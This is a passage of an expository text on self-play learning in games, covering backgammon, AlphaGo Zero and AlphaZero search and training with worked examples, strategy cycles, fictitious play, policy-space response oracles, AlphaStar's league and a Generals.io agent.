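After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately strong public program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences. The best player they evolved won about 45%.

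Only one of ten attempts to repeat this success with the same settings produced even a competitive player. Pollack and Blair concluded that the requirements had tightened too early in the other nine, before challengers were winning often enough. They then tightened the requirements only when challengers had won more than 15% of recent contests. All ten runs in a new set produced competitive players, though none quite matched the original.

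Another experiment tested how much self-play contributed. In a modified version of the method, three networks each trained against one fixed opponent, taken from an early, middle or late stage of the original run. The network facing the weak, early opponent learned fast, then slowed down once it was winning most games. The one facing the strong, late opponent learned very slowly at first because it hardly ever won. A network that played its own current champion did better than all three because its chance of winning stayed near 50%.

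They attribute backgammon's suitability to what they call reversibility. A game stays uncertain while the two sides can still hit or block each other, because a lucky roll can turn a losing position into a winning one. To measure this, they took positions from games their final network played against itself and played out each one with 200 different sequences of dice. The chance of winning started near 50% and spread out gradually, but it typically stayed between about 15% and 85% while the two sides were still in contact.

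A learner in that situation can almost always gain or lose something with its next move. If an early blunder decides the game, every later move leads to the same result, so the learner can't use the result to judge those moves. Random events alone do not prevent this. Pollack and Blair give Monopoly as a counterexample, because it has dice but an early lead in property tends to grow.

They argue that uncertainty also keeps self-play from becoming repetitive. In chess or tic-tac-toe, two copies of a learner can avoid correction by playing for draws or always playing the same kind of game. Backgammon has no draws, and the dice keep creating positions unfamiliar to both sides.

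The measurements support the claim that the outcome of a backgammon game stays uncertain, but Pollack and Blair acknowledge that the link to learning remains a conjecture. They did not compare versions of the game that differed only in reversibility. The figures also come from a single network well below expert level, and Pollack and Blair acknowledge that stronger players might produce fewer reversals.

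Their larger conclusion was that temporal-difference learning had helped TD-Gammon but "was not essential for its success". They based this on their belief that their best players were about as good as Tesauro's 1992 networks that had learned from the raw board. Nobody had yet tested those networks against Pubeval.

Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, made the missing comparison by running 10,000 games for each of his old networks under the same conditions.

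| Learner | Hidden units | Wins against Pubeval |
|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing, main run | 20 | 40% |
| Hill-climbing, best player | 20 | About 45% |
| Temporal-difference learning | 10 | 50.7% |
| Temporal-difference learning | 20 | 55.7% |
| Temporal-difference learning | 40 | 60.2% |

The two methods are easiest to compare at 20 hidden units, where the networks are almost identical. Tesauro estimated that the gap of 11 to 16 percentage points was worth 400 to 550 rating points on the scale used in human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. His networks had a slight handicap because they were trained to win gammons, while the test counted only wins.

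Tesauro suggested that hill-climbing had learned only a linear function. Pubeval consists of two linear functions, one for most of the game and one for the final race, so a network that had learned anything more complex should have been able to beat it. He also repeated Pollack and Blair's experiment, reached 41% at best, and found that the weights were still very small when the network stopped improving. A network of this type with very small weights behaves almost exactly like a linear function, even with hidden units. He left open whether hill-climbing needed more time, had too many weights to adjust at random, or faced some deeper obstacle.

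Tesauro's figures refute the claim that the two methods reached similar skill. They don't undermine the more surprising part of the original result, which he himself praised, that in backgammon an extremely crude learner can go from nothing to respectable play using only self-play and a record of who won. Better use of game results then accounts for much of the remaining gap in skill. Genetic programming, which breeds and selects whole programs instead of adjusting the weights of one network, offers another way to close that gap besides temporal-difference learning. In 2005, *GP-Gammon* reported a player produced this way that won 58% of a 1,000-game tournament against Pubeval.

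## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: search and self-play together

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), combine a neural network with tree search. Both programs use search in training as well as in matches.

Learning from results alone had mostly failed in games without dice, partly because similar positions can have very different values. In Go, a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies, so a network that gives two similar positions the same value may be badly wrong about one of them. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues note in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that two earlier self-play learners for Go, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level.

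Self-play had more success in chess, but with more help from people. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes Meep, a program that started with random weights, learned by self-play and beat international masters in 13 games out of 15. It judged positions using features that people had designed. Like other learning chess programs of its time, it also relied on alpha-beta search. This search looks ahead, evaluates the positions it reaches and carries the values back as in the counter game, skipping branches that can't change the answer.

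Carrying back only the best value is risky when the evaluations come from a neural network. If thirty moves are equally good and the network's estimates contain random errors, the search picks the move that the network overrates most. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of possible continuations, concentrating on promising moves, and averages the estimates in each branch, so the errors tend to cancel. Silver and colleagues suggest that this averaging let AlphaZero benefit from a deep network, whereas earlier chess programs with neural networks could not compete with programs that used faster, handcrafted evaluation functions.

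### How the search chooses moves

The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and +1. The probabilities serve as a first guess at what to play, and the value estimates the final result for the player to move.

The search then runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program adds this position, evaluates it with the network, and updates the average value of every move on the path. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the exact result instead of the network's estimate. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in training, and AlphaZero used 800. Researchers often call this number the search's visits, because each simulation normally examines one new position.

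At every step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

- Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through move a, or 0 if there are none.
- P(a) is the network's probability for the move.
- N(a) is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total for all moves from that position.
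- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

The second term is a bonus for moves to which the network assigns a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as a move receives visits, so the average value matters more. On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule with the values reversed.

Suppose a player has three candidate moves, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c is 2. All the scores start at zero, so the first simulation follows A, the most likely move. The values in the table are made up and are from the point of view of the player choosing the move.

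| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Value found | Visits to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | A | +0.1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A | −0.3 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.28 | B | +0.4 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.35 | B | +0.3 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.40 | B | +0.5 | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.45 | A | −0.1 | 3, 3, 0 |
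| 7 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.49 | B | +0.4 | 3, 4, 0 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.53 | B | +0.4 | 3, 5, 0 |

The second simulation goes one move past A, to a reply that lowers A's average to (0.1 − 0.3) / 2 = −0.1. A's score in the third simulation is therefore −0.1 + 2 × 0.6 × √2 / 3 = 0.47. B now has the highest score, so the search tries it and finds it better than A. The search returns to A in simulation 6 because A's bonus has grown. C has no visits yet, but its score rises with the total number of visits, so a longer search would eventually try it.

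If the search stopped here, the program would play B in a match, because it has the most visits.

### Training the network on its own searches

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero start with random weights and play both sides of every game, running a search before each move. For each position, each program stores the share of search visits each move received. When the game ends, it adds the result to each stored position, from the perspective of the player whose turn it was.

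Training then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + r × Σ w²

- z is the final result and v is the network's value, so the first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result.
- π(a) is the share of visits to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for it. The second term is smallest when the two match.
- The last term adds up the squares of the weights w. It keeps them small, with r as a small constant, and so discourages the network from memorizing its training data.

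In the example, the visits give π = (0.375, 0.625, 0), while the network's probabilities were (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The second term is 0.94 and would fall to 0.66 if the probabilities matched π. Training therefore raises the probability of B and lowers those of A and C. If the network valued the position at +0.2 and the player won, the first term would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training would also raise the network's value estimate.

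The visit counts ease the credit-assignment problem because a search compares alternative moves in the same position. Even a lost game can provide useful training data for each good move the search found. But the visit counts are less reliable than the game's result, because most of their information comes from the network's own estimates.

### Why play tends to improve, and when it may not

The search usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose alone. Training the network to imitate the search improves its first guesses, and the next search starts from those. The results of the new games also show how positions turn out under stronger play, which improves the network's value estimates. Silver and colleagues describe this as an approximate form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between estimating the value of a policy and using the estimates to improve it.

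In a small game, the exact version of this method reaches perfect play. Suppose that in each round a program calculates the exact value of every position under its current policy, then switches to the best move in each position according to those values. In the counter game, after the first round it would choose correctly when one or two counters are left. Those positions would then have the right values, so after the next round its choices one move earlier would also be correct, and so on back to the start of the game.

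Chess and Go programs can't do this exactly. They search a tiny part of the tree, rely on estimated values, and train only on positions that come up in their own games. If the network wrongly assigns a refutation a very low probability, the search may never examine it, and self-play then won't expose the mistake.

Dice varied the games TD-Gammon played, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero needed another source of variety. For the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero picked moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them, instead of always playing the most visited one. It also mixed random noise into the move probabilities for the current position, with a weight of 25%. If half of the noise fell on a move with a probability of 0.001, that probability would rise to about 0.13. The search would then probably try the move, but could still reject it if it turned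 out badly.

*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* points out that sampling only the first few moves restricts exploration deeper in the game, where the search also needs accurate position values. The paper proposes starting some self-play games from an archive of interesting positions.

In AlphaGo Zero, each new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it in self-play only if it won more than 55% of them. This test reduces the risk of adopting a weaker network by chance, but it only shows that the new network beats one particular opponent. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest network.

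In practice, AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the swings in strength that earlier work had led researchers to expect. AlphaZero performed similarly in every independent training run. These results are good evidence that the method works in the games DeepMind tried, but they are not a proof. Plaat wrote in 2020 that many theoretical questions about deep reinforcement learning remained open.

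### From human games to random play

To build the original AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy network to predict human players' moves in 30 million positions from games on the KGS Go Server (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). The network chose the same move as the human player in 57% of positions it hadn't seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier method.

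They then improved a copy of this network through self-play, adjusting it to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself so that it would not adapt too closely to one opponent. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time.

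A second network learned to predict the winner. At first, the team trained it on every position from complete human games. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorized the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training data but 0.37 on new games. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each. This brought the error to about 0.23 on both the training data and new games.

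AlphaGo evaluated positions in its search by averaging the second network's prediction with the result of a rollout, a quick game that a simpler policy played to the end. For the move probabilities, the network trained only on human games worked better than the stronger self-play version. The team attributes this to people choosing a wider variety of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best move.

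AlphaGo Zero simplified all of this by using one network instead of two, dropping rollouts and human-designed features, and starting from random play. It still used some human knowledge, including the rules of Go and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change a position's value. The table below lists the hardware each version used in play, including Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which are chips for running neural networks.

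| Version | Start of training | Self-play games | Hardware in play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | Human games | | 176 GPUs | 5–0 against Fan Hui, European champion |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | Human games | | 48 TPUs | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles |
| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | Human games | | 4 TPUs | 60–0 online against top professionals |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | Random play | 4.9 million | 4 TPUs | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
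| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Random play | 29 million | 4 TPUs | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After three hours, it still played like a human beginner, concentrating on capturing stones. It later discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes David Silver, who led the project, as saying that it then discarded some of these for its own, which top players now study. AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things a human player learns.

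DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human moves. That network was better at predicting what professionals would play, but the self-taught program beat it within the first day of training. This shows that self-play went well beyond imitation, but not that starting from human games does lasting harm. The match against AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing this, since Master began with human games and then used the same learning algorithm. But Master also kept the older hand-designed features and rollouts, so its 89–11 loss can't be attributed to the human games alone.

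### AlphaZero and the Stockfish matches

AlphaZero applied almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero to Go, chess and shogi. It predicted the expected result rather than the chance of winning, because draws are common in chess, and it did not rely on the symmetries of the Go board. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and kept nearly all the settings the same.

Training AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to play the games and far fewer to adjust the network. The first version played 44 million games of chess in nine hours and 24 million games of shogi in twelve. In tests at one second per move, the chess program overtook Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, after four hours of training.

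In the first full match, published in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Critics in the computer chess community objected to the conditions. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time for difficult positions. Stockfish ran on 64 threads but had only 1 GB of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, which critics considered far too little. They also complained that Stockfish was not the latest version and had no opening book, a library of prepared opening moves.

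A year later, DeepMind ran a longer match for the peer-reviewed paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads | 44 processor cores, as in TCEC |
| AlphaZero's wins | 28 | 155 |
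| Draws | 72 | 839 |
| AlphaZero's losses | 0 | 6 |

In further matches, AlphaZero beat a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and another version with a strong opening book. These results addressed most of the complaints but also made AlphaZero's lead look smaller. With draws counted as half a point, its score fell from 64% in the first match to about 57% in the second.

The 2017 paper included evidence that AlphaZero could be beaten. DeepMind also played 100 games from each of twelve common human openings, and AlphaZero lost 24 of these 1,200 games. In one line of the Sicilian Defence, it won three games as Black and lost seven, though it won more than it lost across both colours.

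The difference in hardware is harder to resolve. In 2018, AlphaZero had four TPUs as well as 44 processor cores, and Stockfish could not have used TPUs. Yet Stockfish seems to have the advantage when measured by positions examined, at about 60 million per second compared with AlphaZero's 60,000. The most useful evidence is a match that AlphaZero won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so it did not need equal time on its hardware to win.

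AlphaZero also won 91% of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, and 61% of its Go games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for the same number of steps.

### How much the search adds

DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search by having it play the move to which it gave the highest probability. DeepMind rated the players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

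| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten a professional using search on 176 GPUs. Adding five seconds of search per move raised the network's rating by more than 2,100 points. At least in this test, AlphaGo Zero's superhuman strength therefore depended on searching during play.

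The comparison understates what the search contributed. The network had learned its moves by imitating searches, so even the player without search got much of its skill from them. The test did not include a network trained by self-play without search.

The network's design also affected playing strength. DeepMind trained four networks on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games and paired each with the same search. Replacing the older design with a residual network, which adds the input of each block of layers to its output, raised the rating by over 600 points. Using one network to predict both moves and values added about another 600, even though it made the move predictions slightly less accurate. The combined network needed less computation and, more importantly, had to learn features useful for both tasks.

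### Planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search needs a rules engine to work out the position after each move it considers. DeepMind's MuZero learns a substitute for that engine. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes a network that turns the current board into a hidden state, a set of numbers with no fixed meaning. For each move the search considers, the network calculates a new hidden state and predicts the likely next moves and the value from there.

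MuZero's training rewards only predictions that are useful for planning, so its hidden state doesn't have to match a real board. MuZero remained superhuman in chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record across a collection of Atari video games, whose rules are much harder to write into a search. It used the learned model only for moves simulated during search. A rules engine, or the video game itself, still ran the actual games and supplied the results.

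### Getting more from each game

AlphaZero's training required more computing power than most researchers had. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication for Go, took about 74 GPU-years. Wu reports that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo with about 1.4 GPU-years, running on fewer than 30 GPUs for 19 days. KataGo needed less computation partly because it also learns to predict the final score and the owner of each point, as described earlier, and partly because of several other changes.

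Training the network's value estimate requires many finished games, but training its move probabilities requires deep searches, because a shallow search rarely departs from the network's initial prediction. One change in KataGo addresses this conflict by running a full search on a random quarter of turns and a fast one on the rest, and training only on positions with a full search. For most of the main run, full searches were limited to 1,000 simulations and fast ones to 200, so the average was about 400 per move. This allows roughly two and a half times as many games for the same number of simulations as running a full search every turn.

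Wu also noticed that the noise could lead the search to try a good move but then abandon it after one bad evaluation. KataGo therefore makes the search give each move it has tried a minimum number of visits. Most of these moves are bad, so the program subtracts the extra visits before training unless the move turned out well. The network can then learn from the exploration without learning to play the bad moves.

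Wu found that training KataGo to also predict the opponent's next move helped modestly, and that adding layers that summarize the whole board greatly improved the later stages of training. Some of KataGo's input features are specific to Go, so not all of its efficiency gains would apply to other games. KataGo still started from random play and used no human games.

### How current engines learn

Today's leading Go and chess engines build on this work. KataGo has continued training on games that volunteers generate on their own computers. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, also trains on games generated this way.

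Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search but no longer relies on a hand-written evaluation function. In 2020, its developers added a small neural network that runs quickly on ordinary processors. They have trained later versions largely on positions from Leela Chess Zero's games, using search evaluations and game results as targets. Stockfish therefore also benefits from self-play now, much of it by Leela Chess Zero. The version that AlphaZero beat had no neural network, so those matches are weak evidence of how AlphaZero would fare against Stockfish today.

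## Cycles among strategies and training against many opponents

A new AlphaGo Zero network had to beat the best earlier one before it took over self-play. If a game contains cycles among strategies, a learner can pass this kind of test every time without getting stronger.

If a learner starts by always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, and each new version is the best response to the one before, the second version always plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new version wins every game against its predecessor, yet the third loses to the first, and the fourth is identical to the first. With a win worth +1, every version has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in this game.

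Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace the problem to the assumption in self-play that a version which beats the latest opponent also beats all earlier ones. They note that cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or have hidden information, as in poker or the video game StarCraft.

### Replying to the average of past play

In 1951, George Brown proposed a method called fictitious play, in which the learner replies to the average of all its past play instead of its latest move. The table shows the first ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The three scores are the totals each move would have earned against all the earlier rounds, and the learner picks the move with the highest score. If two moves tie, it picks the one it did not just play.

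| Round | Earlier rock, paper, scissors | Score of rock | Score of paper | Score of scissors | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | | | | Rock |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | Paper |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | Paper |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0 | −2 | +1 | +1 | Scissors |
| 5 | 1, 2, 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | Scissors |
| 6 | 1, 2, 2 | 0 | −1 | +1 | Scissors |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3 | +1 | −2 | +1 | Rock |
| 8 | 2, 2, 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 | Rock |
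| 9 | 3, 2, 3 | +1 | 0 | −1 | Rock |
| 10 | 4, 2, 3 | +1 | +1 | −2 | Paper |

After ten rounds the learner has played rock four times and the other two moves three times each. The moves still cycle, but their average is close to the equilibrium of a third each. The best total score against the past moves stays at 1 as the number of rounds grows, so a best response to the average gains 0.1 per game after 10 rounds and 0.01 after 100. If ties went to the move just played, the runs of each move would keep getting longer and the average would converge more slowly.

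Only the average of the learner's past strategies converges, so the learner has to play that average to benefit from the convergence. It can do this by picking one of its past versions at random before each game.

Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that fictitious play converges in this sense in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. The zero-sum condition matters, because in 1964 Lloyd Shapley constructed a non-zero-sum game in which the averages themselves cycle forever. Robinson's result also requires each reply to be an exact best response to the average, which the learner can't compute in a large game. Neural fictitious self-play, a 2016 adaptation, trains one network to approximate the best response and another to imitate the average of past responses, but Robinson's guarantee doesn't cover this approximation.

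### Separating skill from cycles

Most games are neither pure contests of strength nor pure rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Chess and Go count as symmetric if each pair of players plays both colours. The split is:

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

- φ(v, w) is player v's average result against player w.
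- f(v) is v's rating, which is its average result against the whole population, including itself. The difference in ratings is the transitive part.
- c(v, w) is the remainder, or cyclic part. It averages to zero for every player, so any extra success against some opponents comes with extra losses against others.

Suppose three players have these average results, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

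| Player | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| B | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| C | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |

The ratings alone predict that A scores +0.1 against B and +0.2 against C, and that B scores +0.1 against C. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves +0.4 for A against B, +0.4 for B against C and −0.4 for A against C, which is a weaker version of rock-paper-scissors. This cyclic part is large enough that A loses to C despite having the highest rating.

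The ratings depend on the population. If a second copy of C joins, A's rating falls to (0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.025 and B's rises to (−0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.125, so B becomes the top-rated player even though no player's strategy has changed. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the split to preferences used in aligning language models and proves that the split is unique for a fixed population.

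A game can also have a cyclic part without containing a cycle. If A scored +0.6 against B and +0.3 against C, and B scored +0.6 against C, the ranking would clearly be A, B, C, but the formula would still give a cyclic part of 0.3. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) instead proposes breaking a game into several simpler ones, each either fully transitive or fully cyclic, with at most one transitive.

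### The spinning-top hypothesis

Cycles matter less for self-play if they mostly involve weak players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that this is true of the games people enjoy playing. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is skill and the width at each height is how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, wide in the middle and narrow again at the top.

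"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that very long cycles exist in games such as Go. In the proof, each strategy begins by placing stones in its own half of the board, in an order that encodes an identification number. It then looks up both players' numbers in a shared table, and the player listed as the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, and the opening leaves room for about 1,000 bits, so Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. These strategies are all weak, so the proof does not show how many cycles exist among the strongest ones.

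To study the whole shape, Czarnecki and colleagues tested tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, and small-board versions of Go, Hex and Quoridor. For each game, they produced about 1,000 agents by varying a search program's depth and random choices, included some agents that tried to lose, and had the agents play each other.

To measure the cycles, they computed a Nash equilibrium over all the agents and put every agent with nonzero probability in it into a first cluster. They then removed that cluster and repeated the process with the remaining agents. Each cluster contains a single agent in a fully transitive game with no ties, while all three options in rock-paper-scissors share one cluster. In every game they measured, the clusters were largest among agents of medium strength and got smaller towards the weakest and strongest agents.

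Some games don't have this shape. In Blotto, where players secretly divide their units among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one, the clusters kept growing as the agents got stronger. Kuhn poker, a three-card poker game, seemed to follow the same pattern. This exception matters because the poker programs people care about also have to handle hidden information.

In a game of perfect information, cycles among strategies must eventually shrink as play improves, because such a game has a deterministic policy that no other policy can beat. In tic-tac-toe, the deepest searches reached the end of the game and so played perfectly. It is less clear how far below perfect play the cycles start to disappear, and results from small boards are weak evidence about this for full-sized Go or chess. Weak players later carried out successful attacks on KataGo, which is evidence against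 the claim that cycles disappear in Go at a superhuman level.

Czarnecki and colleagues also analysed 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program, and found a similar shape. They caution that the result describes AlphaStar's agents more than StarCraft itself. Each agent was trained to beat earlier ones, so the earliest agents looked exceptionally bad.

Human games offer a check that does not depend on how researchers generate agents. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used more than a billion game records from the online chess servers Lichess and FICS to measure the size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-way cycles at each rating level. Both peaked at middling ratings and shrank towards the top. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

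Cycles in chess peaked around the most common ratings, about 1300 to 1700. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles make it harder for players to improve beyond this range, but the coincidence doesn't establish a cause. Their data stops at the level of the best humans, so it can't show whether cycles reappear among stronger programs.

### Pools of past opponents

If the hypothesis holds, a learner can keep improving instead of cycling among strategies by training against enough different opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated this with their sampled agents, starting with a pool of the weakest and repeatedly replacing the oldest with the weakest available agent that beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled, but above a critical size, which varied between games, nearly all runs reached the strongest agent. A single agent was enough in a purely transitive game, while no pool was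 large enough in a purely cyclic one.

The simplest way to build a pool of opponents is to keep old versions of the learner. The original AlphaGo trained its policy network this way. OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, trained partly against its current self and partly against earlier versions. A pool like this contains only strategies the learner has already tried, and human players found exploits in OpenAI Five.

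Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a more systematic method called policy-space response oracles. It works as follows:

1. Start with a pool containing one policy that moves at random.
2. Play the policies in the pool against each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture of the policies, such as a Nash equilibrium of the table.
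4. Train a new policy to beat opponents drawn from this mixture, add it to the pool and return to step 2.

The opponents stay fixed during step 4, so any ordinary reinforcement learning method can train the new policy.

Suppose the pool in rock-paper-scissors starts with only rock. The best response is paper, which joins the pool. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so scissors is added next. The equilibrium of all three is to play each a third of the time, and the method stops because nothing beats that mixture. A learner that always played the best response to its latest version would have gone back to rock after scissors.

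If the mixture in step 3 puts all its weight on the newest policy, the method recreates the endless loop. Weighting every policy equally gives a form of fictitious play. With the equilibrium mixture and exact best responses, the method always reaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game, because it eventually runs out of useful policies to add. In a large game this could take an impractical number of rounds, and each round requires training a new policy and playing it against all the others.

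Balduzzi and colleagues compared these options in Blotto and a related game, differentiable Lotto. They also tested a variant that trains each policy in the equilibrium only against opponents it already beats or ties with, because training rock to do better against paper makes it more like scissors, which reduces the pool's variety. This variant produced the strongest pools, and the final agent from self-play did worst. But in Blotto, a pool of every agent that self-play had produced slightly outperformed both the equilibrium and equal-weight versions, so some of the benefit came from keeping a pool instead of only the final agent.

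Recent research on these methods includes *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which uses language models to write each new policy as a computer program.

### AlphaStar's league

The best-known large pool of opponents is the one DeepMind used to train AlphaStar to play StarCraft II. Players build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. The 2019 paper on AlphaStar reported that it reached Grandmaster level, the top tier of human players. Bertrand and colleagues quote the paper's explanation that self-play "is more forgetful", meaning that an agent can lose the ability to beat opponents it no longer meets.

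DeepMind's solution was a league in which agents had different jobs:

- **Main agents** were the ones meant to become strong overall. They played against each other and against earlier members of the league.
- **Main exploiters** trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** trained against the whole league to find weaknesses that its members shared.

An exploiter did not have to play well in general. If it found a crude early attack that beat the main agents, they would keep facing that attack until they learned to defend against it. The league could therefore include strategies that the main agents would never have tried themselves.

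Each exploiter is in effect an approximate best response, so league training includes a search for weaknesses. This search can still miss a weakness that no exploiter learns to exploit.

### Generals.io without a league

More recent work suggests that strong play may not require training against many opponents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that trained only against its current self, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It used no human games and trained for seven days on four GPUs.

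Generals.io is an online strategy game on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each player expands their territory, builds an army and tries to capture the opponent's base, called the general. Players see only the cells near their own territory, and both move simultaneously every half second. The game therefore has the hidden information and simultaneous moves that tend to produce cycles among strategies.

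Two agents moving at random almost never capture a general, so the first games would have produced hardly any results to learn from. Straka and colleagues solved this by starting the generals two to six steps apart and increasing the distance as the agent improved.

They also changed the agent's policy gradually and gave it a small bonus for varying its moves, both of which may have limited cycling. The learner in the rock-paper-scissors example, by contrast, jumped to a new best response each time. In rock-paper-scissors, such a bonus moves the learner towards the equilibrium of playing each move a third of the time. In Generals.io it moves the agent towards random play, so they reduced the bonus during training.

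Straka and colleagues deployed a version that used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training steps. They suggest that averaging may preserve defences against opponents that the newest version no longer meets. This resembles the reasoning behind fictitious play, but Robinson's proof does not apply because averaging weights is different from averaging policies. In tests at the end of training, the averaged network scored about 55% against the latest network.

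The same network played on the public one-on-one ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026 and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. The table gives its results against human players.

| Opponents | Wins–losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rated below 80 | 306–40 | 88.4% |
| Rated 80–89 | 198–37 | 84.3% |
| Rated 90–99 | 263–67 | 79.7% |
| Rated 100 or above | 110–48 | 69.6% |
| Mithraaaa | 189–67 | 73.8% |
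| shimatetsu | 32–18 | 64.0% |

The rows for Mithraaaa and shimatetsu, the two highest-rated humans, include 15 games played after the two months ended, up to 20 September. Within the two months, the agent's scores against them were 184–65 and 25–17. The lead over Mithraaaa is far too large to be luck, but the lead over shimatetsu is less certain, since an agent only as strong as shimatetsu would do at least that well about 14% of the time.

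The win rate falls steadily as opponents get stronger, as it would in a mostly transitive game. Style may matter too. Two opponents whose ratings both peaked at 100 lost by very different margins, 26–6 and 12–9, but these are too few games to distinguish the effect of style from luck.

These results are weak evidence about exploitability because the evaluation did not include an opponent trained specifically to beat the frozen network. Both players in Generals.io have the same options, so the minimax value is 0, and an opponent would have to win more than half its games to prove that the agent is exploitable. No opponent who played the agent at least ten times did so.

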